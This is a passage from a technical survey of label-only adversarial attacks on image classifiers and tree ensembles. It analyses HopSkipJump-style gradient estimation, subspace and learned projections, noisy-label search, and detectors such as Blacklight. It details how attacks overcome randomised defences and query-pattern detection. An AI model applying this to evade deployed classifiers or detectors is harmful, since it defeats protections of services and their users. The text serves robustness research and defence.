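| 1,000 | 0.065 | 0.126 | 0.063 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
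| 1,000,000 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

At 100 queries the cosine doubles, which would otherwise take four times as many queries. *QEBA* gives a higher figure for this case, around 0.06. With ρ at 0.5, the theorem allows at most 0.052, reached when c is at its upper limit of 1. Either the measured ρ was above 0.5 on those images or the *QEBA* figure is too high. Later measurements by a group with some of the same authors, described below, suggest that the figure is too high.

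The subspace also makes the estimate less sensitive to offsets. For the same sampling radius δ, the typical component of a perturbation along the normal is ρδ/√m, compared with δ/√d in the full space, where d is the number of values in the full image. In the example it is twice as large, so the same distance from the boundary is half as many spreads. *QEBA* keeps HopSkipJump's radius of D/d, so the largest offset its search can leave falls from one spread to half a spread, and the worst penalty for the plain average falls from 2.7 to 1.3.

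### The part of the normal that is lost

The cosine for a subspace never exceeds ρ, as the right-hand side of the table shows, because no number of queries can recover the part of the normal outside the subspace. In the example, sampling from the full space gives a higher cosine only above about 59,000 queries per estimate. HopSkipJump uses far fewer than that, so the subspace works better in practice.

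If the apple sorter's tester perturbs only the colour, the subspace has one dimension and ρ is 0.6. A single query is enough to learn that riper apples have higher colour readings. The resulting estimate, (1, 0), has a cosine of 0.6 with the normal, and further queries would not improve it.

A search that takes every step inside one fixed subspace can overestimate robustness, because it eventually looks only for label-changing inputs that it can reach from x\* inside that subspace. If the boundary is flat and at distance r, the nearest of these inputs is r/ρ away. With ρ = 0.5, the search could at best report twice the true distance. A tester with a large budget can avoid this by switching to the full space for the last rounds.

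### Three ways to choose the directions

*QEBA* tests three subspaces, each with 9,408 dimensions for a 224 by 224 colour image.

In the first, the tester draws a random 56 by 56 image and enlarges it to full size by interpolation, which fills in the new pixels by blending their neighbours. This relies on an earlier observation that the gradients of image classifiers tend to have similar values at neighbouring pixels, so much of the normal to the boundary can lie in the space of smooth perturbations.

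The second option uses only low frequencies. The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, writes an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. The tester gives random weights to the coarsest quarter of the patterns in each direction and sets the rest to zero. This again assumes that the normal is mostly smooth.

The third method takes its directions from other models. *QEBA* uses five public image classifiers whose architectures differ from that of the classifier under test, and computes their gradients on 280,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Principal component analysis then finds the 9,408 directions along which these gradients vary most. The method requires that gradients on this kind of image lie mostly in the same subspace, but the models need not share training data with the tested one.

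The theorem assumes that the m directions are perpendicular and of equal length. The cosine patterns and the principal components satisfy this, but the enlarged images do not, because neighbouring points of the small image blend into overlapping patches. Some directions in the subspace then receive longer perturbations than others, and the average is biased towards them. For any linear map W from small random vectors to perturbations, the expected estimate on a flat boundary with normal n points along W·Wᵀn. This is the direction of the part of the normal inside the subspace only if W has perpendicular columns of equal length. Enlarging small images biases the estimate towards the smoothest patterns, which does little harm if the normal is also smooth.

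In complete runs against a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, all three subspaces led to smaller perturbations than HopSkipJump for the same number of queries. The principal components did no better than the two simpler choices, although they use the most information. *QEBA*'s explanation is that 280,000 gradients are too few to find the best directions among 150,528 dimensions.

### How many dimensions to keep

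A smaller subspace has less noise but usually holds less of the normal, so the choice of m is a trade-off. Zhang and colleagues study this trade-off in their paper on PSBA, which extends HopSkipJump. They relate the efficiency of an estimate to the length of the normal's projection onto the subspace, the number of dimensions, and how sensitive the sampling is to the true direction. They prove that an optimal scale exists, where "scale" can mean the perturbation's resolution or its frequency range.

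A rough model of how the best scale depends on the batch size sets ρ² = √(m/d), which gives ρ = 0.5 at m = d/16, as in the *QEBA* example, and ρ = 1 for the full space. The squared cosine is then √(m/d) / (1 + m/(Bα²)), which is largest at m = Bα², or about 0.64 dimensions per query. With 100 queries, the best subspace would have only 64 dimensions. Its cosine would be 0.10, compared with 0.04 for 9,408 dimensions, but could not exceed 0.14 with any number of queries. Real normals need not follow this law at such coarse scales, but the model explains why a search might start with coarse perturbations and move to finer ones as its batches grow.

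According to *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box methods, PSBA keeps HopSkipJump's steps and searches progressively for the best scale for the model under test. On MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the face dataset CelebA, Zhang and colleagues found that the optimal scales were relatively stable across models and datasets. A tester could therefore find the scale on a model they have full access to and reuse it on one they don't.

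### Learned projections

The normals that a classifier produces may lie near a curved surface rather than a flat subspace, and a neural network could learn that surface. NonLinear-BA, a method by Li and colleagues, feeds short random vectors through a trained network f, which turns each one into a full-size perturbation. It then averages the perturbations weighted by their labels, as usual. The networks come from three kinds of generative model: autoencoders, which compress an input and rebuild it; variational autoencoders, which add randomness to the compressed form; and generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to turn random vectors into realistic samples. All three are trained on gradients instead of photographs. For ImageNet, Li and colleagues used 500,000 gradients, 100,000 from each of five reference classifiers.

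Their first theorem extends the *QEBA* bound to nonlinear projections, replacing ρ with the alignment between the derivative of f and the gradient of S. By itself, this bound favours linear projections, because curvature in f lowers the guaranteed cosine. Their second theorem states that, whenever S is curved, some nonlinear projection has a better guarantee than a given linear one.

The proof gives learned projections less support than this suggests. Its nonlinear projection is the linear one multiplied by a factor that depends only on the length of the random vector. All vectors in a batch have the same length, so this amounts to sampling with a slightly smaller radius, which a linear method can also do. Another construction, in an appendix, does bend the perturbations, but it bends them along the gradient of S, which is the direction the tester is trying to find. Whether a trained network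 comes close to such a projection has to be tested empirically, and Li and colleagues note that no search method for one comes with guarantees.

They measured the cosine between the estimated and true gradients during runs on four datasets, with all images scaled to 224 by 224, for HopSkipJump, the three *QEBA* subspaces and the three learned projections. On ImageNet all seven curves stay below 0.04, including those for the *QEBA* subspaces, which is hard to reconcile with the value of 0.06 in the earlier paper. On CelebA, where the classifier only has to decide whether a mouth is slightly open, the highest cosines were around 0.2. Methods with a higher cosine also reached small perturbations sooner, which supports using the cosine to measure the quality of an estimate.

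No projection was best in every experiment. The two kinds of autoencoder were the most consistent and often did better than the *QEBA* subspaces. The GAN was by far the fastest on CelebA, where it needed a few hundred queries to reach a distance that took HopSkipJump more than ten thousand. On the other datasets it stopped improving early. Li and colleagues attribute this to unstable GAN training, but a generator that has learned only a narrow range of gradients would also stop improving early, because its ρ would be small on any image whose normal lies outside that range. Li and colleagues also enlarged the CIFAR-10 and MNIST images to show the savings in high dimensions, so the results on those datasets do not show how much a projection helps at the original size.

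### Estimating in a generative model's latent space

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* moves the estimate into the latent (compressed) space of an autoencoder trained on photographs. An encoder turns the original image x\* into a short vector, and a decoder G turns such vectors back into images. The method adds Gaussian noise vectors to a latent boundary point, decodes the results, and queries the classifier on them. It then averages the noise vectors, weighted by their labels, to estimate the boundary's normal in the latent space, and takes the next step there too.

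For small perturbations, this resembles the previous method. If J is the derivative of the decoder, the expected latent direction on a flat boundary is Jᵀn, and a small step along it changes the image by J·Jᵀn. A small learned projection has the same expected direction, as does the interpolated subspace, with W in place of J. The cosine is therefore still limited by ρ, the share of the normal's length that the decoder can express near that point.

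A decoder also loses detail, so a decoded image differs from the photograph even before any perturbation. The 2026 method avoids this by decoding both the perturbed vector and the original one, and adding only the difference between the two results to x\*. For a given photograph, the decoded original is fixed, so the possible differences form a shifted copy of the set of decoded images, which has at most k dimensions, where k is the length of the latent vector. The paper describes this step as expanding the search space to as many as 2k dimensions, but its theorem covers the differences between all pairs of decoded images and gives only an upper limit. The better results must therefore come from the kind of perturbation, not from a larger space.

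After 1,000 queries against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with any wrong label counting as success, the average structural similarity between the perturbed and original images in the experiments was 0.98 (1 means identical). A pixel-based method with the same search path reached 0.68. Because the path is the same, this is a fair test of the change of space. But the index compares local structure, which favours smooth perturbations, so the higher score could come from a more accurate normal or from a less visible change.

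### Perpendicular perturbations

Perturbations that are exactly perpendicular to one another avoid the noise that independent ones add by overlapping slightly. On a flat boundary their expected cosine is about 0.80√(B/d), which exceeds the value from the sample-size law by a factor of

√(1 + 0.64 B/d)

The gain depends only on the ratio of queries to dimensions. At B = d it equals the gain from querying each coordinate once, but a randomly rotated set of perpendicular directions achieves it for every normal, including one with only a few large components. With 100 queries, the gain is about 4% on a 28 by 28 image and 0.02% on a 224 by 224 colour image.

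Li and colleagues' theorem and the one in *QEBA* assume perpendicular perturbations, but both methods draw independent ones, because that takes less computation and independent perturbations are almost perpendicular in many dimensions. With 100 queries in 9,408 dimensions, using independent perturbations changes the cosine between the estimated and true gradients by only 0.3%. With 64 queries in a 64-dimensional subspace, making the perturbations perpendicular would raise the cosine by 28% and take negligible computation.

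### Directions borrowed from other models

The principal components in *QEBA* are thousands of directions chosen with the help of other models. A tester can also use a single direction, the gradient of a similar model at the current point, as a first guess at the normal. This is worthwhile because classifiers trained on similar data often have similar weaknesses, a property called transferability.

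*Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) develops this idea as "prior-guided" gradient estimation. Its loss for an estimator is the expected squared distance between the true gradient and the estimate, after scaling the estimate by the constant that minimizes this distance. For estimates of length one, the loss equals the squared length of the gradient times one minus the square of the expected cosine between the estimate and the gradient, so a smaller loss means a higher expected cosine.

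The sample-size law puts a price on a borrowed direction. Let a be its cosine with the true normal. On a 224 by 224 colour image, a direction with a = 0.05 is worth about 590 queries, and one with a = 0.1 is worth about 2,400, for every estimate in the search. If the tester also samples random perturbations perpendicular to the borrowed direction and reaches a cosine of c with the remaining part of the normal, the best combination has the cosine

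√(a² + (1 − a²)c²)

The squared cosines of the two sources add, so the combined cosine depends mostly on the larger one. If the borrowed direction has cosine a = 0.1 with the gradient and the estimate from 100 queries has cosine c = 0.02, the combined cosine is 0.102. The queries add almost nothing until the batch reaches thousands. If a = 0.01, the borrowed direction raises the cosine of the same 100-query batch by about 10%.

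The best combination depends on a, which the tester does not know. If the borrowed direction is useless and the tester gives it the same weight as the estimate, the cosine falls by a factor of √2. The tester can check whether the direction is useful with fairly few labels, by adding a small amount of it, say 2% of the perturbation's length, to each random perturbation in half of the batch and subtracting the same amount in the other half. On the large image with a = 0.1, a centre on the boundary gives +1 for about 78% of the first half and 22% of the second. For a useless direction the two shares are equal. A batch of 100 is enough to distinguish these cases, and any offset from the boundary shifts both shares the same way.

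Chen and colleagues describe how Brunner and colleagues had earlier steered the random walk of the Boundary Attack with low-frequency noise and a substitute model's gradient. This saved many queries, but Chen and colleagues point out that it works only if the substitute resembles the model under test, so they left it out of HopSkipJump. They do suggest combining the two approaches for large images. The risk is greatest when evaluating a defence, because a defence that changes the boundary can make the substitute's gradients useless while the estimate from labels still works.

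## Random labels and defences aimed at the estimate

The calculations so far assume that a classifier always returns the same label for the same input, but some classifiers do not. A faulty connection can corrupt answers, a service can send successive queries to different versions of a model, and some defences add randomness on purpose. The average of labelled perturbations tolerates random labels well, but the binary search that finds the boundary does not.

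### What wrong labels cost the average

Suppose the classifier reverses each label φ with probability ε, independently of everything else. The expected label is then

(1 − ε) · φ + ε · (−φ) = (1 − 2ε) · φ

The expected estimate shrinks by the same factor, so it still points along the normal, and the signal factor α becomes (1 − 2ε)α. The sideways noise stays as it was, because wrong labels are also independent of the perturbation's sideways components. By the sample-size law, the number of queries needed for a given cosine grows by the factor

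1 / (1 − 2ε)²

This is 1.23 when 5% of the labels are wrong, 1.56 at 10%, 4 at 25% and 100 at 45%. At 50% the labels contain no information. In the apple example, one wrong label among the four lowers the cosine from 0.98 to 0.82 or 0.57, depending on which apple the machine mislabels.

Wrong labels do more damage when the centre lies off the boundary. At an offset of three spreads, few perturbations cross the boundary, so if 5% of the labels are wrong, there are nearly 40 false labels of −1 for each true one. With the baseline, this offset multiplies the number of queries needed by 44 when the labels are correct and by about 1,900 when 5% are wrong. At an offset of one spread, the factor rises only from 1.5 to 2.1. Finding the boundary accurately therefore matters even more when labels are noisy.

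### One wrong answer in the binary search

If one answer is wrong, a binary search discards the half of the interval that contains the boundary. Later correct answers then make the search converge to the mislabelled point.

In the apple example, the search runs from the unripe point (0, 0) to a ripe one and should end 83% of the way along. If the machine wrongly labels the halfway point "ripe", the search never goes past it and ends there, 0.4 from the boundary, where perturbations of length 0.1 all give "unripe".

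HopSkipJump's search takes 15 queries on a 28 by 28 greyscale image. If 5% of the labels are wrong, 54% of searches contain at least one error. An error in the tenth query leaves the centre about 11 spreads from the boundary on average (if the search line meets the boundary at a right angle), and earlier errors leave it further away. Making each query three times and taking the majority label cuts the error rate to 0.7%, but one search in ten still contains an error. Repeating queries is wasteful for the average, because three different perturbations give more information than one perturbation queried three times.

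Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured the damage on 500 MNIST digits. They replaced a fixed share of a small network's labels with a random other class and compared their own algorithm, PopSkipJump, with HopSkipJump and with the random walk of Brendel and colleagues. The table gives the median distance from the original image to the boundary point that each method found, and the median number of queries. (The main text of the paper prints the same distances divided by 100.)

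| Method | Distance, exact labels | Distance, 5% changed | Distance, 10% changed | Queries, exact labels | Queries, 5% changed | Queries, 10% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 0.61 | 2.16 | 3.67 | 12,844 | 13,333 | 13,108 |
| HopSkipJump, majority of three | 0.59 | 0.75 | 1.32 | 38,532 | 42,009 | 40,813 |
| Random walk (Boundary Attack) | 0.46 | 15.58 | 15.84 | 27,560 | 27,561 | 27,551 |
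| PopSkipJump | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 14,270 | 17,856 | 17,931 |

With 5% of the labels changed, HopSkipJump would have made the network look three and a half times as robust as it did with exact labels. PopSkipJump came within 10% of its noise-free result with about 25% more queries.

In this experiment, changing a label does not always reverse φ. If the network predicts the original class, any change turns −1 into +1. If it predicts one of the nine other classes, only one of the nine possible changes turns +1 into −1. Changing a share ν of the labels therefore multiplies the signal by 1 − (10/9)ν, and the number of queries needed should rise by a factor of 1.12 at ν = 5% and 1.27 at ν = 10%. The number PopSkipJump used rose by factors of 1.25 and 1.26, respectively.

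The two increases are almost equal, probably because PopSkipJump allowed for only two noise settings, "none" and one other, which the paper gives as 0.9. If 0.9 stands for 1 − 2ε, the algorithm would enlarge its batches by a factor of 1.23 at either noise level. The test therefore shows that the method works with a roughly suitable batch size, but not that it matches the batch size closely to the noise.

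### A search that allows for errors

PopSkipJump replaces the binary search with a Bayesian one, which assigns a probability to every possible position of the boundary and updates these probabilities after each answer. It assumes that the probability of the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the search line. The curve's centre, its steepness, and the noise level ε that persists far from the boundary are unknown.

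The algorithm starts by treating all combinations of the three unknowns on a grid as equally likely. At each step, it queries the candidate point on the line whose label should give the most information about the unknowns, then updates the probabilities with the answer. A wrong answer makes the true position less likely without ruling it out, so later answers can correct the error.

The search returns a boundary point and estimates of the steepness and the noise. The algorithm uses these estimates to compute α, then uses α in the sample-size law to find how many queries it needs to match the cosine that HopSkipJump would reach in the same round with exact labels. As the noise disappears, the search becomes ordinary bisection and the batch shrinks to the size HopSkipJump uses.

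The Bayesian search uses few queries but a lot of computation. In the noisiest settings that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tried, the estimates used over a hundred times as many queries as the search but took a comparable amount of time, partly because the search has to wait for each answer before choosing the next point.

After each step, HopSkipJump tests whether the new point still has a changed label and halves the step if it does not. PopSkipJump also omits this test, which is unreliable when labels are random. Its Bayesian search can locate the boundary without it.

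With exact labels, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues multiplied HopSkipJump's default batch size by factors of up to five. Each round then made more progress, but the distance reached for a given total number of queries hardly changed. They conclude that their batch-size formula is not essential to the method's success. The search and the larger sampling radius are therefore more likely reasons for it.

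### When the label changes gradually

Some classifiers choose a label at random according to their class probabilities instead of always returning the most likely one. Far from the boundary they almost always return the same label, while near it they choose between two labels with nearly equal probability. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues plotted the probabilities along search lines and found S-shaped curves for almost every image they checked, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The curves for their CIFAR-10 network were closer to a step.

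Let W be the width of the transition, and suppose that the probability of the label +1 rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 across it. The mean label then rises from −1 to +1, with a slope of 2/W. If the spread β is much smaller than W, a perturbation with normal component βt has a mean label of 2βt/W. Multiplying by t and averaging gives

α ≈ 2β/W

For small perturbations, the signal is now proportional to their spread, because they barely change the odds of either label. For wider perturbations, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive an exact formula, and the table gives its values for a centre in the middle of the transition.

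| Width of the transition, W/β | Signal factor α | Queries needed, relative to a sharp boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 16 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 1,600 |

This is why a very small radius, harmless with exact labels, requires many more queries with random ones. PopSkipJump's search allowed for transitions spanning 0.1% to 10% of the line's length. On MNIST, HopSkipJump's radius makes the spread about 0.005% of that length, so its estimates would need between 77 and 770,000 times as many queries as on a sharp boundary. With the larger radius that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues chose, the spread is 1% of the length and the estimates would need at most 16 times as many.

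They saw the effect on a classifier that samples its labels, when they gave HopSkipJump enough repeated queries to match PopSkipJump's distances. With its original radius, HopSkipJump needed several orders of magnitude more queries than PopSkipJump. The larger radius greatly narrowed the gap, but PopSkipJump still needed far fewer queries.

A gradual transition also has an advantage, because the centre can lie anywhere well inside it with little loss of signal. An offset of several spreads would ruin the estimate on a sharp boundary but does little harm if the transition is 100 spreads wide.

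Labels sampled in this way also reveal the class probabilities, whereas a classifier that always returns its most likely label does not reveal them. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that repeated queries of the same input recover these probabilities to any precision.

### Randomised defences

Several proposed defences make a classifier random in order to spoil gradient calculations. Adding Gaussian noise to every input before classification is the easiest to analyse. Let σ be the standard deviation of this noise in each input value. On a flat boundary, the label of x + βz is the sign of βt + σs, where t and s are independent standard Gaussian variables, so

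α = 0.80 · β / √(β² + σ²)

The number of queries needed rises by a factor of 1 + (σ/β)². For a 32 by 32 colour image with pixel values between 0 and 1, noise of σ = 0.01, and a boundary point at distance 1 from the original, this factor is about 2.9 million with HopSkipJump's radius. It is about 10 with PopSkipJump's radius for CIFAR-10.

The noise does not move a flat boundary. The two labels are equally likely exactly where the label switched without noise, so the nearest input that changes the label is as close as before. The boundary takes more queries to find, but the classifier is no more robust. The noise can move a curved boundary, so whether a particular defence helps has to be measured.

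Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested input noise, dropout (switching off random units inside the network) and random cropping and resizing, along with classifiers that sample their labels. They used 500 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and kept only images that the network labelled correctly at least 75% of the time under one of the cropping settings. After 32 rounds, PopSkipJump's median distance was almost the same for every kind and level of noise, and close to HopSkipJump's on the undefended network. HopSkipJump failed even at low noise levels. They conclude that the defences offer almost no extra robustness to label-only methods.

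The noise did increase the number of queries. At high noise levels a run could take a million, compared with about 14,000 on MNIST with exact labels. According to the paper, the feasibility of such searches depends greatly on the noise level. Someone measuring robustness on their own model can run a million queries, and the distance is the result that matters. On a service that limits queries, needing more of them does protect the model, even though the noise does not move the decision boundary.

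In these comparisons, accuracy under perturbations of a fixed size reflects both the search's success and the mistakes that random labels cause on unperturbed images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues instead used their full access to the model to find the point on the line from the original image to each search result where the original and new classes become equally likely, and measured the distance to that point. This distance does not depend on how noisy the labels are.

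Chen and colleagues had already tested HopSkipJump against region-based classification, which samples many points around an input, classifies each, and returns the majority label. On MNIST, with 2,000 queries, they found label-changing inputs for 82% of images when no pixel could change by more than 0.3, and for 93% within a Euclidean distance of 3. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, HopSkipJump did about as well as a method that had full access to the model and was designed for this kind of defence.

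A majority vote is random only where the vote is close, so the transition is narrow. This may explain why HopSkipJump worked without a Bayesian search. It was still unstable at first because the search could not locate the boundary reliably, and Chen and colleagues fixed this by stopping the search at 1% of the line's length. This looser tolerance requires a larger radius. A radius of 0.28 times the distance to the original image keeps the offset within one spread, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues later used the same radius for MNIST.

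### Defences that change only the scores

Much recent work defends classifiers that return scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies all the raw scores of a query by the same random positive number. This disrupts comparisons between the scores of different queries, but the highest score stays the highest, so a tester who uses only labels gets the same answers as without the defence.

The same is true of the method in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, which alters the reported probabilities by a limited amount and always keeps the top label. Its deterministic alterations make the slope of the reported margin point away from the true one, which misleads a tester who estimates gradients from scores. The paper argues that a tester can average out random noise with enough queries but cannot average out a consistent error.

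The evidence comes from score-based methods with at most 1,000 queries per image. On a CIFAR-10 network, one such method, Square Attack, found a label-changing input within a fixed Euclidean distance for 88% of images without a defence, 25% with input noise, 13% with random scaling and 4% with gradient confusion. Gradient confusion's advantage was less consistent on an ImageNet vision transformer, where random scaling or another earlier defence did better in several tests. These figures don't measure robustness to label-only methods, because gradient confusion and random scaling leave the network's labels unchanged.

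To mislead the label-only estimate in the same consistent way, a defence would have to return wrong labels, which would reduce the classifier's accuracy. Chen and colleagues mention that a service could instead limit queries near the boundary, or add an "unknown" class for low-confidence inputs, which widens the boundary into a band. Legitimate users with ambiguous inputs would then also get no useful answer.

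### Detecting the pattern of queries

A service can also try to detect the attack's queries. Detection protects the service without making the model more robust, because it leaves the classifier and its decision boundary unchanged. A robustness test on one's own model should therefore run without it.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) detects attacks by the similarity of their queries. It rounds each incoming image's pixel values coarsely, divides the image into overlapping strips of 20 or 50 values, and turns each strip into a short code with a one-way hash function. It keeps 50 of these codes as a fingerprint and flags the query if more than 25 of them match those of an earlier image. Perturbed copies around a boundary point differ by far less than one rounding step in almost every pixel, so their fingerprints are nearly identical.

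In tests on four image datasets, the system flagged HopSkipJump after six or seven queries on average and caught 96% to 98% of the attack's queries. It falsely flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images. When the system rejected every query it flagged, no attack run succeeded within 100,000 queries. An earlier detector that cleared its memory after each alarm caught fewer than 2% of HopSkipJump's queries on CIFAR-10.

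The service cannot store fingerprints for ever, so Li, Shan and colleagues clear them periodically, for example once a day. Detection weakens when attackers are allowed larger perturbations. With four times the usual perturbation limit on CIFAR-10, the system detected only 40% of HopSkipJump runs. Lowering the threshold from 25 to 15 matching codes did not improve this figure and raised the false-alarm rate to 0.74%.

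Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, look at the changes between successive queries instead of the queries themselves. Take three independent perturbations u₁, u₂ and u₃ of length one. In many dimensions they are almost perpendicular, so their inner products are close to zero. The two successive changes are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂, each of length √2, and

(u₂ − u₁) · (u₃ − u₂) ≈ −u₂ · u₂ = −1

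The cosine of the angle between successive changes is therefore −0.5, an angle of 120 degrees. This holds for any centre, radius and classifier, because it depends only on the perturbations being independent. For a 32 by 32 colour image, the cosine typically differs from −0.5 by only about 0.01. A binary search moves back and forth along one line, so its successive changes have cosines of +1 or −1. The measured pattern for HopSkipJump has peaks at all three values.

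The average angle alone would not distinguish the queries from ordinary images, because three unrelated photographs are also three independent points. The supplement to *Mind the Gap* reports a mean cosine of −0.49 for ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The variation around the mean does differ. For the photographs, the standard deviation is about 0.39, probably because they differ in brightness and contrast and share large-scale patterns, so they do not behave like random vectors in 3,072 dimensions.

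Park and colleagues' detector therefore uses the whole distribution. It collects the last 256 cosines in a histogram, which it passes to a small neural network trained to recognise several label-only and score-based methods. It flagged at least 99.99% of HopSkipJump's query sequences on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and every sequence from *QEBA*, which was not in its training data. When the methods were modified to evade similarity-based detection, no HopSkipJump runs succeeded against this detector, while 75% succeeded against Blacklight.

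Each cosine compares consecutive queries, so the detector needs them in an orderly sequence. Park and colleagues acknowledge that many unrelated queries in between can defeat it, and they add a filter that removes them first. With the filter, the detection rate was above 99% even when ordinary queries far outnumbered attack queries.

False alarms depend on what the service's ordinary users send. The detector raised none on shuffled CIFAR-10 images or on street scenes from a moving car, and flagged 1.3% of infrared images taken from aircraft. On nearly identical frames from films, it flagged 18%, compared with 25% for Blacklight. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, describe the trade-off between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms as fundamental to detectors that look for similar queries.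 The problem is worst for services that classify video, because consecutive frames are almost the same.

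## Models without gradients: trees, thresholds and rounded inputs

A decision tree's scores are constant within each region of inputs, so S has no useful gradient. In *SoK*, a survey of black-box methods, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) call gradient estimation "illogical" for non-differentiable models and regard differentiable approximations of them as an open question.

Even when a model has no gradient, the average of labelled perturbations estimates the gradient of the smoothed label function F. The missing gradient still matters, however, because F depends on the spread β of the perturbations. On a smooth boundary, the direction of ∇F approaches the normal as β shrinks, so all small values of β give nearly the same direction. On a tree's boundary, two reasonable values of β can give quite different directions, each correct for its own scale.

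### Faces and corners

A decision tree compares one input value at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf, which holds a score. A random forest averages the outputs of many trees, and boosted trees add them up. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) explains that the inputs that reach a given combination of leaves, one per tree, fill an axis-aligned box, and that the score is constant inside it. The decision boundary consists of the faces where boxes with different labels meet. S usually jumps from negative to positive there without being zero, so for these models the boundary is the surface where the label changes.

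The normal to a face of an axis-aligned tree's decision boundary points along a single coordinate axis. On a 28 by 28 image, the plain average from 50 queries has a cosine of only about 0.20 with this normal. However, the average's component along the normal's axis is about 0.80, while each of the other 783 components is noise with a standard deviation of 0.14. Keeping only the largest component therefore gives the exact normal more than 99% of the time. HopSkipJump does not use this, since Chen and colleagues designed it for classifiers in general.

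Where two faces meet, the estimate combines their normals. Suppose the apple machine now uses a tree that labels an apple "ripe" only if its colour exceeds 1 and its softness exceeds 0.5. The boundary has a corner at (1, 0.5). Around that corner, the label of a Gaussian perturbation βz is +1 when z₁ and z₂ are both positive, which happens a quarter of the time, and −1 otherwise. The label is therefore twice an on-off indicator of this event, minus 1. The "minus 1" adds nothing to the average of φz₁, because z₁ averages to zero. The positive half of z₁ contributes 0.40 to its average, and z₂ is positive half of the time, so

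E[φz₁] = 2 × 0.40 × ½ = 0.40

By symmetry, E[φz₂] is also 0.40. The expected estimate points midway between the two normals, at 45 degrees to each, and has length 0.56, compared with 0.80 on a flat face. In high dimensions, the plain average needs twice as many queries as on a flat face to reach the same cosine, or 1.5 times as many with the baseline.

The radius β does not matter exactly at a corner, because a corner has the same shape at every magnification, but it matters a great deal nearby. At the centre (1.03, 0.5), which lies on the softness face 0.03 past the colour threshold, the estimate is about 0.3 degrees from the softness axis with β = 0.01 and 38 degrees from it with β = 0.1. Trees also approximate slanted boundaries with staircases of small faces. A small radius gives the direction of one stair, while a radius that covers many stairs gives the slope of the whole staircase,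 which is more useful if the next step is longer than a stair.

### What a corner does to the next step

For the unripe apple at (0, 0), the closest ripe apple is the corner itself, at a distance of 1.12. On a smooth boundary, the line from the original input to the closest point lies along the normal. Here the line has direction (0.89, 0.45) and the estimate is (0.71, 0.71), so the cosine between them is 0.95. No ripe apple is closer than the corner, so a tester can't take this gap as a sign that a closer point exists nearby. Chen and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, this cosine approaches 1 as HopSkipJump proceeds, but the proof assumes that S is twice differentiable and that its gradient stays away from zero on the boundary, and no tree meets these conditions.

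A step from the corner slightly increases the distance. Moving 0.4 along the estimate leads to (1.28, 0.78), and the search back towards (0, 0) stops at (1, 0.61), on the colour face, at a distance of 1.17. With a small radius, the estimate at this point is (1, 0). A step of 0.2 along it and another search back lead to (1, 0.51), at a distance of 1.12. The iterates stay near the corner and settle only as the steps shrink.

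With more input dimensions, the closest boundary point can be a corner where many faces meet. If the closest label-changing input differs from the original in m values, each of those values is just past a threshold. Moving one or more of them back across their thresholds must restore the original label, since otherwise a closer label-changing input would exist. Around that point, only perturbations that keep all m values past their thresholds get the label +1. The table extends the calculation to m values, for inputs with many more dimensions than m.

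| Values at a threshold, m | Share of +1 labels | Signal | Queries relative to a flat face, plain | Queries relative to a flat face, with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.56 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.35 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.11 | 51 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.005 | 26,000 | 100 |

Moving the centre off a flat boundary can only weaken the signal, but in a corner like this a small offset strengthens it. If the centre lies 1.5 spreads inside all ten faces, half of the labels are +1 and the signal rises from 0.005 to 0.44. A tester who sees very one-sided labels near the end of a run on a tree model can therefore try moving the centre slightly further into the changed class.

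### A random forest on thresholded pixels

Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on a model that set each pixel of an MNIST digit to 0 or 1, depending on whether it exceeded a threshold, and then passed the result to a random forest. The attack searched over the original greyscale images. The model classified 96% of ordinary test images correctly with a threshold of 0.1 and 94.5% with a threshold of 0.5.

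With the threshold at 0.1, HopSkipJump changed the label of about 96% of the images within a Euclidean distance of 3, using 1,000 queries each. This is weak evidence for the gradient estimate, because a tester could come close to that rate without any search. Raising every darker pixel to just above 0.1 moves an image by at most 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 and turns the forest's input into an array of ones. The forest gives that array the same label every time, which is wrong for about nine images in ten.

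The threshold of 0.5 is a better test, because the same trick could require a distance of up to 14. HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, and 99% of the images were within that distance after 25,000. The random walk of Brendel and colleagues still had a median distance of 5 after 25,000 queries. A distance of 3 can push at most 36 black pixels past the threshold, and a distance of 5 at most 100, so the average of labelled perturbations helped find the pixels that mattered. Chen and colleagues did not compute the smallest possible distances for this model, so it is unknown how close HopSkipJump came to them.

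### Boosted trees with a known answer

For boosted trees, an exact solver can find the smallest perturbation that changes the label, although the problem is NP-complete and the solver can be very slow. Zhang and colleagues compared the exact distances with those found by HopSkipJump and by their own method, LT-Attack. LT-Attack has full access to the trees and moves from one combination of leaves to a neighbouring one. The table shows average Euclidean distances for ordinarily trained models, with inputs scaled to between 0 and 1.

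| Dataset | Exact minimum | LT-Attack (full access) | HopSkipJump (labels only) |
|---|---|---|---|
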